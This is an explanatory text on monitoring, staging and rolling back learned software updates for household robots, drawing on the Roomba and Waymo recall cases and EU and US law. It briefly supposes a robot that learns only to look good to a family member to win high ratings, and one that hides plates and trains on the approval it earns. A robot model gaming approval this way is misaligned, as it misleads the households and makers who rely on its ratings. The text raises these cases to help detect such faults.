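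In the forum post *Latest App (3.17.4 and Firmware (3.12.0) Update Experience and Issues* (January 2026), the owner of a Yarbo snow-clearing robot complained that it had developed new faults after an update and damaged a car. Nobody appears to have verified the claim. The owner suggested that the company let a group of keen owners test each update for a month before its general release. Such a group would probably catch a robot that drives into cars, but would be less likely to catch one that confuses somebody with poor hearing.

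Drawing the homes at random is better but can still include very few homes of a particular kind. If 3% of homes have low shelves, 300 random homes include about nine of them. Those nine do 90 tasks on the first day, so the limit for them is about 1 in 30. The maker could deliberately include 60 such homes, which would do 600 tasks and lower the limit to 1 in 200.

This would place more of the early risk on people who may depend heavily on their robot. It would be fairer to run the update in other homes for several days first, then ask these households for permission and offer them a quick way back to the old version. The first stage should also last at least a week or two, because some chores come up only at weekends, some faults take time to develop, and a robot that has learned only to look good to Ben will still get excellent ratings on its first evening.

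### Signals that something is wrong

Serious incidents are too rare to be the only signal, so the maker also has to watch for smaller signs of trouble.

| Signal | What a rise may indicate | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per 100 chores | The robot gets stuck or alarms people | People often correct a good robot needlessly |
| The same correction twice in a week | The robot has misread or lost a lesson | Two people may want opposite things |
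| Undo requests | The robot has learned things nobody meant to teach | Many owners may not know that they can undo a lesson |
| Complaints by type of household | The update harms a particular group | Some people never complain |
| Chores that families stop requesting | People have given up on the robot | The family may be on holiday |

The maker needs a comparison group of similar homes that keep the old version, or it may blame the update for changes caused by something else, such as Christmas. Suppose each group does 3,000 chores, with 60 takeovers under the old version and 90 under the new one. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(60 + 90) ≈ 12, so a difference of 30 deserves investigation. Staff should also check whether one home accounts for most of the difference.

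The maker should choose the signals and the stopping rules before the release, when nobody is under pressure to keep it going. For example, one burn could stop the release immediately, and a rise of a third in takeovers could pause it. Watching too many signals makes false alarms likely. If a maker watches 20 independent signals and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

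Average approval is a poor stopping rule because it can rise while a minority of homes gets much worse. Suppose an update makes the robot move faster. In 9,500 homes, approval rises from 80% to 84%. In the other 500, where someone walks with a frame and the robot now cuts across their path, it falls from 80% to 40%. The new average is:

0.95 × 84 + 0.05 × 40 = 81.8%

The maker's chart shows the update as an improvement. The decline appears only when staff separate the results by household type, which requires knowing which homes have someone who walks slowly. Staff could ask owners a few voluntary questions during setup, or find homes where approval fell sharply and work out what those homes have in common.

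A fall in corrections can be equally misleading. Suppose Ana's family asks the robot to clear the table 20 times in a fortnight and corrects it four times. After an update, the family asks only five times and corrects it twice. The number of corrections halves, but the rate doubles from 20% to 40%. The maker can catch this by dividing corrections by chores and tracking how often people use the robot.

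People who keep using the robot but stop correcting it are harder to notice. If the robot used to make ten mistakes a week and Ana corrected 60% of them, the log shows six corrections. If it now makes 12 and she corrects 25%, the log shows three, even though the robot has got worse. The maker can't tell from the log whether she is satisfied or has given up. It has to ask some households, including those that have stopped making corrections, and compare their answers with inspections of finished chores.

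### The Roomba update of 2021

Two faulty updates show how such problems spread. The faults were software errors, not behaviour learned from users' feedback. But a fleet model that had learned the wrong behaviour would reach homes in the same way, through an update that most owners never asked for.

In February 2021, Roomba owners began to complain that their robot vacuums seemed drunk. According to the BBC's *'Drunk' robot vacuums spark complaints from owners*, the robots spun around, bumped into furniture and drove away from their charging docks diagonally. One owner's robot went back to recharge five times while cleaning a single room, but charged for only eight minutes in total. The maker, iRobot, acknowledged that an update had caused problems for "a limited number" of its i7 and s9 models. Griffin (2021), in *Robot vacuums go out of control after software update*, reports that the affected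 owners had version 3.12.8 and that Roombas update themselves, so some owners might not have known that anything had changed.

iRobot's *Roomba i Series Software Release Notes* date that version to 20 January, about five weeks before the press reports. They describe a new option to start cleaning with a full bin, along with unspecified bug fixes and usability improvements. An owner whose robot was circling the sofa would have found no mention of navigation.

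iRobot normally sends out a new version over a few weeks, and iRobot's *Roomba® 100 / 1000 Series Software Release Notes* describe the same practice for a newer range, with the latest version dated August 2026. A gradual release limits the damage only if somebody notices the trouble in the first homes and stops. For a vacuum, one useful signal would be the share of trips that end at the dock. For a kitchen robot, it could be the share of objects that end up where they belong.

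The repair was also slow. iRobot offered to restore the old software for owners who sent in their serial numbers, and said a corrected version would take several weeks to reach everyone. The next version in its release notes, dated 10 May, fixes robots that circled randomly or took wavering paths. The notes for 8 September still list improvements to "drunken behaviors". In the notes, iRobot doesn't link either entry to version 3.12.8, so some of those faults may have had another cause.

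No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a home robot that got worse because its maker trained a fleet update on owners' feedback. Few robots that learn this way are in private homes yet, and a maker that found such a fault might not publish it.

### Robotaxis and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, gave a much more detailed chronology of a faulty update in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo's cars had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus with flashing red lights but drove on because their software wrongly determined that they were blocking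 it or another priority vehicle.

The feature had existed before without causing this behaviour. A household robot could have the same problem. Suppose it has an old rule to step aside for people, and an update makes it expect the grandmother to walk past much more often. It may then step aside when it should be holding a hot pan steady. Testing the prediction and the rule separately could miss this, so the maker has to replay the whole chore.

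Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. No incidents are known from the earlier weeks of narrower use, perhaps because few of the cars met a stopped school bus. Engineers found the cause in October after noticing that such incidents had become more frequent. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the last repair, even though Waymo owned and monitored all 3,067 vehicles itself. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the fault, but it knew of 12 traffic citations, the last on 14 November, while the fix was still being installed. Releasing a fix in stages limits the harm if the fix is itself faulty, but exposes some people to the original fault for longer.

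The incidents continued. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and it declined the Texas authorities' request to suspend service. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

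The software had stopped and asked a person, who gave it the wrong answer. An Expert helping a household robot could make the same mistake. If the robot asks whether a cup is empty and the Expert carelessly says yes, the robot spills tea on the floor. If the maker trains on that answer, the data will include a wrong label. So monitoring has to cover the people who help the robot as well as its software.

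In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. Neither statement gives the rate of incidents, which also depends on how many cars are on the road and how often they meet a school bus. Some school buses in Austin carry cameras that record passing cars, so reports may be more complete there than elsewhere. Most kitchens have nothing comparable from which a robot's maker could learn that its repair had failed.

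### Going back to the old version

When a signal crosses its stopping threshold, the maker should first stop the update from reaching more homes. It can then switch off only the affected chore, which is faster than replacing the whole policy. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo took a similar step in April 2026, when it restricted freeway driving after six incidents in which its cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix. It kept the restriction until it had improved how it handled freeway closures. On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June.

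In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways because of a series of construction-zone incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country and was still working on a remedy on 20 November. Switching off a task quickly prevents further harm, but a household robot's maker needs good evidence that the repair works before switching the task on again. A month without burns is not such evidence if the robot carried no hot pans during that month.

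The maker should keep a copy of the old version on each robot, so that the robot can switch back without a long download or a serial number from the owner. The program that installs updates should be separate from everything the update changes. TechSpot's *Samsung confirms faulty update bricked its smart refrigerators, promises an emergency fix* describes South Korean owners whose fridges stopped working after an update. If a faulty update also disables the installer, the maker may have to send a technician to every home. Robots that are switched off will also miss the rollback. If 2% of a fleet of 10,000 are off, 200 robots will still have the faulty version when someone turns them on.

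Even a complete rollback of the software may not restore the old behaviour. Griffin mentions Roomba owners who said that rolling back did not always fix their problems. Slashdot's *iRobot Says It'll Be a Few Weeks Until It Can Clean Up* (2021) relays reports that the update had erased some robots' maps of their homes. These are owners' claims, but it is plausible that lost maps caused some of the lasting problems, since reinstalling the old software would not restore them.

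A learning robot has more to restore. Suppose it used to carry cups 20 cm above the table, and an update raises this to 30 cm. Ana tells it to carry them 10 cm lower, and the software stores that as a preference. After the rollback, the robot subtracts 10 cm from the original height:

during the update: 30 − 10 = 20 cm

after the rollback: 20 − 10 = 10 cm

Corrections that users make during a faulty update can cause errors after the maker withdraws it. Ana's correction was reasonable when she made it, but now that the old policy is back, the robot hits the fruit bowl with the cup. A LoRA adapter trained on top of the faulty version can cause the same problem. The maker should save each home's preferences and adapters before the update. After withdrawing it, the maker should show the household which lessons came later and ask whether they still apply, because deleting all of them would also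 remove a new rule about the child's allergy.

The faulty version also leaves data behind. If robots used the cupboard more often for two weeks and families approved, training the next version on data from those weeks would bring the habit back. Staff should set aside everything recorded under the faulty version, including the families' corrections, until they have checked it. The corrections may mislead because "lower" meant lower than a height that the robot no longer uses.

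People's habits are harder to reset than the robot's software. During the faulty update, Ana may have started to clear the cups herself, and the grandmother may have begun to hide hers in the bedroom. The restored robot then finds no cups on the counter and gets no corrections, which its software may treat as evidence that it is working properly. The maker should tell families plainly what went wrong and which chores they can trust the robot to do again. Some families will still watch the robot closely for months and take over early, more because of the faulty version than because of how the restored one behaves.

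### Legal duties in the EU and the US

Four EU laws have provisions on products that keep learning, though some may not apply to a household robot. Article 15(4) of the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after the maker puts them on the market. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. One example of such a loop is a robot that hides plates, earns approval for it and then trains on that approval.

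This duty depends on whether the robot's AI counts as high-risk. Under the text adopted in 2024, that includes AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Software that decides how close the robot's arm may come to a person could qualify, while software that remembers where the plates go probably would not. The high-risk duties for AI in such products do not apply yet.

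The Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. Under it, control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" must not make a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The regulation also requires a log of the safety software versions that the maker uploads after sale, available for five years after each upload. But it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. That exclusion easily covers a robot vacuum, but it is less clear whether it covers a humanoid that carries pans, opens doors and works beside a child.

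If the Machinery Regulation does not cover the robot, the General Product Safety Regulation (2023/988) can fill some of the gap. It has applied since December 2024 and lists a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the things to consider when judging its safety. It also requires makers to act on dangerous products, inform consumers and notify the authorities.

The Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, determines who pays after an injury or damage to property. It applies, through national laws, to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The maker can't escape liability by showing that the robot was safe on delivery if the defect came from software or updates under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for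 safety. Under the directive's introductory text, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Ana's corrections may have contributed to a burn, but the maker can't assume that this shifts the blame to her.

In the United States, NHTSA's recall rules cover motor vehicles and don't apply to household robots, but they show that fixing a fault online doesn't by itself meet a company's legal obligations. Waymo had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but decided on a recall on 2 December and told the regulator on 10 December. Before that, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had asked the company whether it had developed a fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall.

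The Consumer Product Safety Commission would normally be the agency responsible for a household robot. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a maker must report to it within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Sending out an unannounced update does not remove that duty. The maker would very likely have to report a robot that has learned to hand knives to a child, but would not have to report one that puts plates on the wrong shelf.
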